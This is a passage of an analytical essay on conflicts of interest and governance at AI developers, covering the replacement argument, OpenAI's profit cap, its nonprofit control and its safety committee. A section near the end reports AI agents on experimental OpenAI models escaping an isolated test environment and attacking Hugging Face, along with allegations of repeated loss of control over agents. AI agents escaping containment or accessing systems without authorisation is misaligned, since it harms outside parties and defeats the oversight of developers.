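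Developers' critics have interests too. A rival gains customers if Anthropic looks untrustworthy. A writer who has predicted for years that safety promises will fail gains esteem when one does. After the February announcement, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, asked people to notice how often his cynicism turned out to be right. Organisations that study AI safety may have the opposite incentive, since Anthropic's founders have promised most of their shares to philanthropy and could one day fund these organisations. People with very different views about AI signed an open statement against Anthropic in November 2026, and no single interest explains all the criticism. Even so, critics' claims need the same tests as the company's.

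Critics can make themselves more credible by saying in advance what would prove them wrong. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to go ahead with almost any model whose delay would be costly. He has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if the company ever takes a long pause at significant cost to itself.

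## Power, prestige and the claim that someone worse would lead

Fame and the power to decide when a model is ready can bias a founder as much as money can, but she can't disclose them, sell them or give them to charity as she can with her financial stake in the company.

### When prestige is harmless

Kolodny distinguishes regard that people merit from regard that they don't. Patients who admire a surgeon's skill don't rank below her as people, because they are responding to something she does well. But people who defer to someone because of her family or race place her above others, and Kolodny thinks people have a claim against this kind of regard.

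By this standard, founders who build a remarkable AI system may enjoy the applause, and they deserve admiration for building it. That admiration is no reason to defer to them about who should control the system, because a person can be brilliant at making models but poor at judging when to stop.

Prestige can make people behave better. Geoffrey Brennan and Philip Pettit, in *The Economy of Esteem* (2004), describe an "intangible hand" that works alongside the invisible hand of the market. People want others to think well of them, so they behave better when watched. This is much cheaper than a regulator because observers only have to form an opinion, but it works only if they can see the conduct that matters. A chief executive who delays a model because it could help someone make a virus may win praise if newspapers report the delay. If her staff quietly fix the problem before anyone expects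 a release, no outsider will admire her for it. Outsiders readily notice an impressive new model, so developers probably gain esteem more reliably from capability than from caution.

A good reputation also helps a developer hire. In December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was about to make huge counteroffers to OpenAI's first recruits. He suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. He also told Musk that the recruits felt great and were joking that DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of the founders' emails. Such esteem is a means to the mission, like an investor's return, because it attracts people the company might otherwise have to pay more.

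Prestige becomes a problem when it depends on being more careful than one's rivals. Esteem is comparative, as Brennan and Pettit emphasise, so a founder admired as humanity's protector would lose that distinction if a regulator made her rivals just as careful, or if a public laboratory did her job equally well. She therefore has a stake in seeming indispensable, even if she has given away all her shares. Impersonal Justification would require her to give up some of her power if a less unequal arrangement worked as well.

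### Altman's missing shares

Altman is the closest example of someone who has control without ordinary financial gain. In October 2026 he still had no direct stake in OpenAI. Dina reported that he said he had only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment in Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that he had confirmed the indirect interest in court in May. He also testified that he gave the nonprofit $3.75 million when it started, and that he later gave early employees equity interests worth several times that.

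A chief executive with no shares in his own company can still profit from its decisions if he owns part of a supplier. World Auto Forum's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman denies betraying Elon Musk* reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, showed jurors a document listing Altman's $1.7 billion stake in Helion Energy, a fusion power company. Molo alleged that Altman had a conflict of interest when he helped negotiate transactions with companies in which he had invested. Chang (2026) writes in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks* that OpenAI's confidential filing for a stock market listing is likely to bring closer scrutiny of such dealings.

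Molo also challenged Altman for not mentioning his indirect interest in OpenAI when he told a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in the company, The Mendocino Voice reported. Mentioning it would have helped senators decide how far to trust him, even though the interest may be too small to influence anything he does.

When *Vanity Fair* asked whether he does the job for power, Altman replied that this "would be closer to true". He said it was the most interesting and impactful job in the world and that he wanted to leave a mark. He also regretted turning down shares, which he said had "weirdly" destroyed trust, possibly because people know roughly how to discount the claims of someone who wants to get rich. When someone seems not to care about money, they wonder what he wants instead and may suspect something worse.

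Having no shares may still have made it easier for Altman to put the mission first, as he promises to do, because he wouldn't lose a fortune if the share price fell. But it didn't remove his personal interest in staying in charge.

### What the founders feared

Before OpenAI existed, Altman and Musk were discussing who should control advanced AI. On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI would be developed anyway, he thought, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first".

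A month later, Altman proposed in an email that a foundation should own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it wasn't obvious what that meant, "the 5 of us would decide", referring to Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Researchers would get equity in Y Combinator's startups, so that their financial rewards would be "uncorrelated to what they build". Altman had noticed the financial conflict of interest and tried to avoid it, but his plan would still have let five wealthy men decide what was good for everyone else when the answer wasn't obvious.

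Musk was worried about DeepMind, and in February 2016 he complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". That April he wrote that he and his co-founders had created OpenAI so that no single company or person would control AI. By the following year, two of those co-founders, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, feared that Musk might become that person. On 20 September 2017, they told him that the company they were negotiating could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. Musk had said he didn't want such control, but they thought the negotiations had shown how much it mattered to him.

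Brockman and Sutskever shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". In an email reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman*, they told Musk that it was therefore a bad idea to set up "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". Their objection is close to Pettit's view of domination, because even if Musk had excellent intentions, only his own will would have restrained him.

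In the same email, they also told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgment during the negotiations. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it connected to his political goals, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. Musk replied that afternoon, "Guys, I've had enough," and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay, according to Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

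OpenAI published some of these emails while fighting Musk's lawsuit, so the selection may favour its side. But the emails are embarrassing to Altman, and they were written in private, years before OpenAI was worth hundreds of billions of dollars. They are good evidence that the founders sincerely feared one person controlling AI. They also suggest that each founder saw this danger more easily in others than in himself.

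### The replacement argument

Altman's email of May 2015 contains an early version of an argument that developers still use:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI whatever we do.
2. If we stay out, someone less careful will lead.
3. Everyone is safer if a more careful developer leads.
4. So we should try to lead.

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, its founders wrote that the world would need a leading research institution able to put "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". Anthropic makes the argument more explicitly in the constitution it published for Claude in 2026, which describes the character and behaviour it wants its models to have. It calls its position "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others.

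People have founded one AI developer after another on the same reasoning. Altman and Musk started OpenAI because they feared Google. Musk left in 2018 and, according to OpenAI, said that Google needed a relevant competitor and that he would build one himself. A group of OpenAI researchers later left to found Anthropic, and Musk founded xAI in 2023.

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, could take a job at a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and advance the research faster. Williams thought utilitarians would have to tell George to accept, and that in doing so they would ignore how closely his actions are tied to his convictions.

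George's case for accepting the job is stronger than a founder's case for starting a company in one important way, because he would fill a vacancy that exists anyway and would do less harm by working slowly. A founder creates a new competitor, which can lead only if it works fast. According to emails published by OpenAI, Sutskever told Musk in July 2017 that to be in the business of building safe AGI, OpenAI had to "have the best AI results each year" and secure an overwhelming advantage in hardware.

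Some evidence suggests that new competitors make everyone hurry. OpenAI's founders had wanted someone other than Google to develop advanced AI first, but their release of ChatGPT in 2022 led Google's management to declare a "code red" and rush out a rival chatbot. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a "vicious cycle" in which companies loosen their safety commitments, AI development speeds up, and the extra speed gives them a reason to loosen the commitments further.

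Suppose a careless company is certain to lead if nobody else joins, and the chance of a catastrophe is 20% if it leads but 10% if a careful company does. A newcomer has a 40% chance of taking the lead, but the extra competition adds 3 percentage points to the risk whoever wins. If the newcomer really is careful, its chance of leading lowers the risk by 4 points on average, but the added competition cancels 3 of them, so the total falls only from 20% to 19%.

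The newcomer may be wrong about itself, however. Joining reduces the risk only if

*c* × *w* × *d* > *r*

where *c* is the probability that the newcomer really is careful, *w* is its chance of leading, *d* is the reduction in risk from having a careful leader, and *r* is the risk that the extra competition adds. With these figures, *c* has to be more than 75%. At 50%, joining would raise the total risk to 21%.

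### Who judges who is careful

If four companies each claim to be the most careful, at most one is right. An outsider who can't tell them apart should give each claim a probability of no more than 25%. Several companies could be right if they made the more modest claim that they are more careful than whoever would otherwise lead. Either way, the outsider learns almost nothing from hearing a company praise itself. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit, he and Altman each claimed to be faithful to OpenAI's mission. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) took their testimony as a sign that no head of an AI company can easily present himself as morally superior.

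The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, gives outsiders some independent evidence by regularly grading the main developers on safety. This year Anthropic came first out of nine with a C+ and a score of 2.66, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. Three companies failed: xAI scored 0.65, the Chinese company DeepSeek 0.47 and the French company Mistral 0.33. No company got an A in any category. The grades rely on public data and on what companies tell the institute, so they may partly reward openness rather than safety.

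Musk had warned for years about careless AI developers, yet his own company, xAI, received an F. The grade doesn't prove he was insincere, but it shows that a founder's fear of AI guarantees little about how careful his company will be. Carefulness can also change quickly, so a developer that deserved to lead when it was founded may not deserve to a few years later. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), xAI fell from fourth place to seventh between one edition and the next, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth.

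### The best case for joining

Defenders of the replacement argument can point out that its main prediction came true. DeepMind was already five years old when Altman wrote to Musk, and companies in the United States, China and Europe now build advanced AI. Without OpenAI or Anthropic, powerful AI might have arrived later, but it is hard to believe that nobody would have built it.

The argument is also stronger for a company deciding whether to quit than for one deciding whether to join. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, its customers would move to its rivals, many of its researchers would follow, and the other developers would have one less competitor but still plenty of reasons to hurry. In the formula, *r* could be quite small for a company that is one of nine, while *w* is still large for one at the front. So someone could think Anthropic's founders were wrong to start the company but should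 keep it going.

The argument can be right even though everyone makes it. Honest and dishonest witnesses both swear that they are telling the truth, so a court looks for other evidence instead of assuming they are all lying. The gap between 2.66 and 0.33 in the Future of Life Institute's scores is large, and even someone who distrusts the details of the grading could reasonably prefer that the top-scoring companies lead.

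A company at the frontier can also study the most capable models before outsiders have access to them, and its warnings are harder to dismiss. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, public attention to the danger surged, and it grew further when the chief executives of frontier AI companies called for a slowdown. People who had never built an advanced model had given similar warnings for years with less effect.

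Defenders can add that staying out of AI development can also harm people. If a careful team could have prevented a disaster but stayed out to avoid complicity, the people harmed would have good reason to ask why.

These are good arguments, and together they make it implausible that careful people should never work at the frontier. But the calls for a slowdown also weaken the claim that powerful AI is coming whatever anyone does. If the leaders of the main companies would all prefer to go slower, it is coming so fast partly because they keep building it. This is a little like Cohen's kidnapper, whose own refusal to return the child makes his premise true, except that the kidnapper could return the child on his own, whereas no single developer can stop the race. But a developer can support laws and agreements that would slow its rivals and itself together, and if it does, it can use the replacement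 argument in good conscience. Resisting such measures helps keep the argument's first premise true.

### When "us" carries weight of its own

When a company says "we should lead", it may mean "the most careful developer should lead, and that happens to be us". This reason applies to whichever developer is most careful, so it would equally be a reason for the company to step aside if a more careful one came along.

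In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A company that thought its own leadership was valuable in itself would have no reason to make that promise. It is unclear whether OpenAI would keep the promise, because it would first have to agree that the rival was the safer choice.

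A developer could test whether it is favoring itself by writing down what makes a company fit to lead before checking which companies qualify. The criteria might include publishing the results of dangerous-capability tests, letting outsiders examine models before release, and having delayed a product even though the delay hurt the business. If a rival then does better on these criteria, the developer should want the rival to lead. If the developer rewrites them each time it falls behind, it is concerned with its own position. Taken at face value, the Future of Life Institute's scores would give eight companies a reason to prefer that Anthropic lead. Those companies would probably dispute the scoring, perhaps with reason, but they would owe the public better criteria.

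A founder may say she trusts herself because she knows her own intentions and can only guess at other people's. This might reasonably influence her decision to join, although the experiments on bias suggest she should be modest about it. It can't justify her power to the public, because every other founder knows his own intentions too.

A researcher who refuses to build AI may also give special weight to her own role. If she says, "I won't do this, even if somebody worse does it instead", her reason is personal, as George's would be. She can still demand impersonal reasons from founders without hypocrisy, because the rule that "my" adds no weight applies to justifications for having power over other people, and refusing gives her no such power.

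### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic launched its public offering, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build recursively self-improving AI, meaning AI that builds better AI, while warning that it could "concentrate power and escape human control". They say the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public, even though it has quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests. They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

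*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureate in economics Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Several moral philosophers also signed, including Jeff McMahan, Peter Railton and Kolodny. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, as saying that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything" but all see the danger of a company that convinces itself its dominance is the greater good.

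Such a varied group is unlikely to share a single bias, but its members may have incompatible reasons for signing. Someone who fears that Anthropic will dominate the industry might want more companies to compete with it, which someone who fears the speed of the race would want to avoid.

Anthropic's best answer to the main charge is the replacement argument. If self-improving AI is coming anyway, a company can warn about it and try to build it first without contradicting itself, just as George could hate the weapons and still take the job. Jared Kaplan defended dropping the promise to pause in a similar way. "Quietly" also seems an unfair description of the best-known change to Anthropic's pledges, since the company published the new policy and explained it to *TIME*.

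In its announcement, the Center for AI Safety also charged that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage and has lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The first charge is awkward for Anthropic because, under the replacement argument, the race is a regrettable necessity rather than a selling point. But a company that has to raise money for the race can hardly avoid telling investors how it hopes to win.

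The lobbying charge matters more. A developer that says it must lead because others are careless should welcome rules that would make them take more care. Anthropic can reply that in 2025 it endorsed SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and that asking for changes to a bill is not always an attempt to weaken it. To settle the question, one would have to check, bill by bill, whether the changes Anthropic wanted would have made its rivals safer or only made things easier for Anthropic.

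Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's chief executive, signed the statement a few months after their institute ranked Anthropic first for safety. The ranking and the statement are consistent, because the most careful of nine companies can still be dangerous. The replacement argument requires only that Anthropic be more careful than the companies that would otherwise lead.

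## OpenAI's profit cap and nonprofit control

A developer can give outsiders better evidence of its care than its own word by changing what its holders stand to gain, or by letting somebody else overrule them. A decoupling device is a legal or financial arrangement meant to separate control of AI from gain in this way. Four questions help to judge one:

1. Which gain does it separate from control: money, power or esteem?
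2. Whom does it bind?
3. Who can undo it?
4. Has anyone ever used it against the holders' interest?

The last question is the hardest to answer from a device's written terms alone. A device that has never made the holders give anything up might be working perfectly, because they have behaved well, or not working at all. OpenAI has tried several devices since 2019, and some have been tested in practice.

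### The 2019 profit cap

Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, written by opponents of OpenAI's later restructuring, recounts that OpenAI set up a for-profit company under its nonprofit's control in 2019 because it needed more money than donors would give. The company could pay each investor or employee up to a fixed multiple of their original investment or stake, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. The multiple was 100 for the first round of investors, and OpenAI expected to set lower ones in later rounds. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

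An investor who put in $10 million in the first round could get back at most $1 billion.

| What the stake would pay without a cap | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | $0 |
| $500 million | $500 million | $0 |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |

Below $1 billion, the investor keeps every extra dollar, as in an ordinary company. The investment would have to grow by about 58% a year to reach the cap in ten years. Until it reaches the cap, the investor has the same reason to want OpenAI to hurry as a shareholder in any other fast-growing business.

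A profit cap changes an investor's incentives once returns get close to it. Suppose the cap is $1 billion and releasing a model early is equally likely to double or halve the value of a stake. If the stake is worth $100 million, the average result is $125 million with or without the cap, so the gamble looks attractive. If the stake is already worth $1 billion, the average without the cap is $1.25 billion. With the cap, the investor gains nothing if the value doubles and loses $500 million if it halves, so the average is $750 million and the investor should prefer caution.

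A much lower cap would have had this effect sooner, but it might have left OpenAI without investors. If a venture has a 2% chance of success and otherwise loses everything, a cap of 100 times the investment allows an average return of up to $2 per dollar invested, while a cap of three times allows at most six cents. The high cap was therefore defensible as a way to raise money, at least from people who invested when success looked unlikely.

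The profit cap was meant to limit investors' share of the wealth from AGI, not to slow its development. Altman said in 2020 that a company that succeeded in building AGI might capture all future value in the universe, which was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". The cap had little bearing on how carefully OpenAI would behave while building AGI.

Even very successful investors could remain far below a cap of 100 times their investment. Microsoft invested $13.8 billion, according to Fortune (2026), and by October 2025 its stake was worth about $135 billion, slightly less than ten times as much. Microsoft had its own terms, which reportedly included a claim to roughly 49% of OpenAI's profits (The Decoder), but under the first-round terms the cap would not yet have reduced its returns. A cap on returns also could not affect the power and esteem of a chief executive who, like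 Altman, had no shares.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Nonprofit control was meant to provide a check that the profit cap could not. The nonprofit's directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors, and on 17 November 2023 they dismissed Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Gioino (2026) in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. Four days after the dismissal, Altman was returning to his job and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

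The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman. But most of OpenAI's value lay in the knowledge of its staff, who could leave, and Microsoft was ready to hire them. Many employees also had money at stake, since they were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. They may also have had other reasons to rebel, since some admired Altman and the directors had given them very little explanation. Still, the structure left investors with influence even though they had no votes, and it gave employees a financial reason to side with whoever seemed most likely to keep the company growing.

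An independent review concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, so the episode was not clearly a contest between safety and profit. If the review is right, the episode tested whether the directors could remove a chief executive, and it is only indirect evidence of what would happen if they tried to stop a dangerous model. That evidence is discouraging, because directors get much of their information about a model from the chief executive. If they can't remove one they no longer trust, they will find it hard to act on their doubts about a release.

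Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School think OpenAI's directors harmed their own cause, and they compare the company with the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli company permanent rights, which they had tried to prevent. Fried told Gioino that OpenAI's directors similarly achieved "the exact opposite of their mission", because Altman stayed while they and many safety researchers left.

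Two cases can't establish a general rule, and nobody knows how OpenAI would have developed if the directors had never acted. If the independent review is right, it is also doubtful that they were pursuing safety. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* nevertheless concludes that OpenAI as a whole has clearly functioned as a for-profit company since at least November 2023. That goes further than the evidence, because directors who lose one fight may win another if they prepare better. They would need a successor the staff would accept and reasons they could publish on the first day.

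### What the law asks of a public benefit corporation

OpenAI's next structure relied on the public benefit corporation (PBC), a form that Anthropic also uses. Under Delaware law, a PBC's directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. That benefit can be very broad. Anthropic's is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" (quoted in Lévesque, 2026, *Public Good or Private Gain?*), which a director could cite in favour of either releasing a model next week or waiting a year.

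The duty to balance is easy to satisfy. Directors meet it if their decision is informed and disinterested, and is not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it. They could give safety a little weight and profit a great deal and still be within the law. Under a 2020 amendment, owning shares in the company does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in balancing, unless it would in an ordinary company. The presumption for a trustee with a similar stake in her own decisions is nearly the opposite.

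Shareholders who sue to enforce the balance must together own at least 2% of the shares, which would be worth $25 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation in OpenAI's latest funding round. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%, so a stock market listing would make it far easier to sue OpenAI's directors. But only shareholders could sue, and most shareholders who complain about a balance want more profit. The company must also report to shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted the public benefit, but Delaware does not require it to show the report to anyone else.

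A PBC can become an ordinary company. Delaware used to require the votes of two-thirds of the shares, but since 2020 it has required only the directors' approval and a simple majority of the shares. Musk's xAI shows how little the label may mean, although it was a Nevada company and so under different rules. It began as a benefit corporation but had dropped that status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. The public found out only when CNBC reported the change in August 2025.

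PBC status therefore allows directors to sacrifice profit for safety without requiring them to in any particular case. This helps if the directors are conscientious, because shareholders can't easily punish them for caution. But it doesn't advance what Kolodny calls Least Discretion. Directors of an ordinary company have to serve its shareholders, while a PBC's directors may choose among three sets of interests, and hardly anyone outside the company can challenge their choice.

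### The 2025 recapitalisation

*Not For Private Gain* says that in December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a typical public benefit corporation, alongside a separate nonprofit that would do charitable work but have no explicit role in AI safety. A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to protect the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) complained of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable purpose and its plans. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, negotiated changes, and OpenAI completed a revised plan on 28 October 2025.

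The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft got 27%, and employees and other investors own the rest. The new company has no profit cap. Instead, the Foundation will receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, according to Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission*. The Foundation also holds a special class of shares that lets it appoint and remove the company's directors, so its control does not depend on the size of its stake.

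Whether the nonprofit gained or lost from the exchange depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose that under the old caps investors and employees could have received at most $1.2 trillion altogether, and that the company would have paid them first. Ignoring the possible extra shares, the nonprofit's position would be as follows:

| Total paid out over the company's life | Nonprofit's share with the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26% |
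|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $0 | $0.26 trillion |
| $1.62 trillion | $0.42 trillion | $0.42 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $8.8 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The $1.2 trillion figure is hypothetical, but any such figure gives the same pattern. The nonprofit does better than it would have under the old structure if OpenAI is an ordinary success, and much worse if OpenAI becomes so rich that the cap would have mattered, the outcome that worried Altman in 2020. Not For Private Gain (2026) describes the restructuring as a major loss for the public, but acknowledges that the Foundation can now begin spending sooner.

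The exchange also gave the Foundation, which controls the company, a direct interest in its share price. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, presents this as an advantage in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), because the more successful the company is, the more the Foundation can give away. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and if the Foundation still owns 26%, a safety delay that cut OpenAI's value by 1% would cost the Foundation $3.25 billion that it could have spent on curing diseases. The Foundation would want to avoid that loss for the sake of strangers, but this motive could still bias a judgment about whether a model is safe, perhaps more easily than greed would, because nobody would feel ashamed of it.

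### Terms agreed with the attorneys general

OpenAI made 20 concessions to get its plan approved. The most important is that when the company's directors make decisions about safety and security, they must consider only its mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. On other matters, they may also weigh shareholders' financial interests, as in any public benefit corporation.

This rule resembles the trustee's duty to act solely for the beneficiary, and it puts something like Kolodny's Duty to Exclude into a company's charter. It is weaker than trust law, because a director who benefits financially from a decision can keep the money, and someone who suspected a breach would have to show what the directors were thinking. Not For Private Gain also points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions count as being about safety and security. A decision to spend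 less on monitoring might count, or the company might treat it as budgeting.

The terms give considerable power to the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board. It can require the company to reduce a risk and halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, and the Foundation had a year to find a second director who also didn't sit on it. The company must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, and must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, so OpenAI could not drop its public purpose as easily as xAI did.

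Fortune found that OpenAI had meanwhile removed every reference to safety from the mission statement in its tax filings. Fried told Gioino that the omission was "not that consequential", because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to attend to safety. He is probably right, although the omission looks bad. A binding rule about what directors may consider matters more than the wording of a mission statement, as long as somebody enforces it.

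### The safety committee's record

When OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, Altman was a member, according to OpenAI (2024). Zico Kolter now chairs it and is on the Foundation's board but not the company's. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models. He said that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that nobody had resisted when it used its authority.

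This is the best evidence that one of OpenAI's mechanisms has worked against the power holders' commercial interest. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders knew which models the committee delayed, for how long and why. Delaying a minor product for a week would cost almost nothing, but delaying a flagship model for three months when a rival is about to release its own could cost billions. The lack of resistance could mean that OpenAI's managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything they badly wanted to refuse.

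The committee also comes late in the process. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, an internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough. Stokel-Walker stresses the difference between having a legal right to intervene and using it. The committee's members are part-time directors, and to object they have to know enough about a model to question a judgment the company's experts have already made.

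They seem to have little help overseeing the company. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain could find no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to this work, although it had hired people to make grants. The Foundation also had no chief executive. Taylor testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about who does safety research, which the Foundation doesn't need to do itself in order to oversee the company, but it does need staff to check the company's work.

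Nine of the 11 directors of the Foundation, which oversees the company, also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the first year under the agreement. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, own shares. Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner. These ties don't prove that anyone made a bad decision. But the rule that directors must ignore shareholders' interests does not mention the directors' own interests in OpenAI's suppliers and customers, which could affect their judgment just as much.

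The Foundation did meet its deadline for a second separate director, appointing Paul Christiano in September. He led research at OpenAI until 2021 on making AI systems do what people intend, and later founded a nonprofit that works on the same problem. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he joined the safety committee and attends meetings of the company's board without a vote. *OpenAI Report Card* suggests the appointment was a public relations move, because it came amid an uproar over safety. That may explain the timing, but Christiano is also one of the few people who could see what is missing from the company's technical reports.

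### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped an isolated testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

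OpenAI had warnings before the attack. In late June, staff responding to suspicious activity linked it to a test but advised that the test did not have to stop. In early July, the agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed this kind of testing three days later. The company has acknowledged that one of its main monitoring systems was not running on these tests. Not For Private Gain concludes that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable, and rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that only the mission should count in safety decisions. Nobody outside the company knows whether the safety committee had heard about the earlier problems.

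OpenAI's account is more favourable. It published a technical report in August and strengthened the isolation and monitoring of its tests. It also paused some work on its next model, Astra, when early results suggested that the model might be dangerously good at hacking. *Path to Astra* rated the model at the highest risk level for hacking in OpenAI's own framework, which committed the company to stronger safeguards. OpenAI said the safety committee would oversee its investigation of the attack. In November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would evaluate OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring, under rules that cover conflicts of interest. These steps must have taken time and money, though OpenAI took them when its reputation was already suffering.

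The incident also does not prove that OpenAI put profit first. People who want only to be safe can still misread a warning, and models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. But the incident does reveal a gap in the mission-only rule, which applies to directors and not to the employees who decided to continue the tests. Those employees had deadlines to meet, and many had shares in the company. The committee's best-known power, to halt a release, did not help either, because OpenAI had not released these models. The agreement also lets the committee oversee development, but it can do so only if someone tells it what is happening.

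On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued both the Foundation and the company. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. He alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had told the public about only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

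Bonta wants OpenAI to give up any profits that came from the alleged violations. This would partly serve the same purpose as the trustees' no-profit rule, which OpenAI's own structure lacks. For a company of OpenAI's size, giving up those profits could also matter much more than the civil penalties he is seeking, which are $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

### Enforcement and a stock market listing

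The attorneys general are almost the only outsiders who can hold OpenAI to its promises. Musk tried, but he lost on 18 May 2026 because he had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. The trial was still useful to the public, because Kolter and Taylor testified under oath about matters that OpenAI had never described in detail.

The annual report on the mission should have made such testimony less necessary. The first was due around the end of October 2026, a year after the recapitalisation, but there is no sign that OpenAI had published it by early December. Not For Private Gain had asked that it cover when the safety committee used its powers, what staff the committee has, and how directors handle their double loyalties. OpenAI could answer most of these questions in a few pages without revealing anything useful to competitors.

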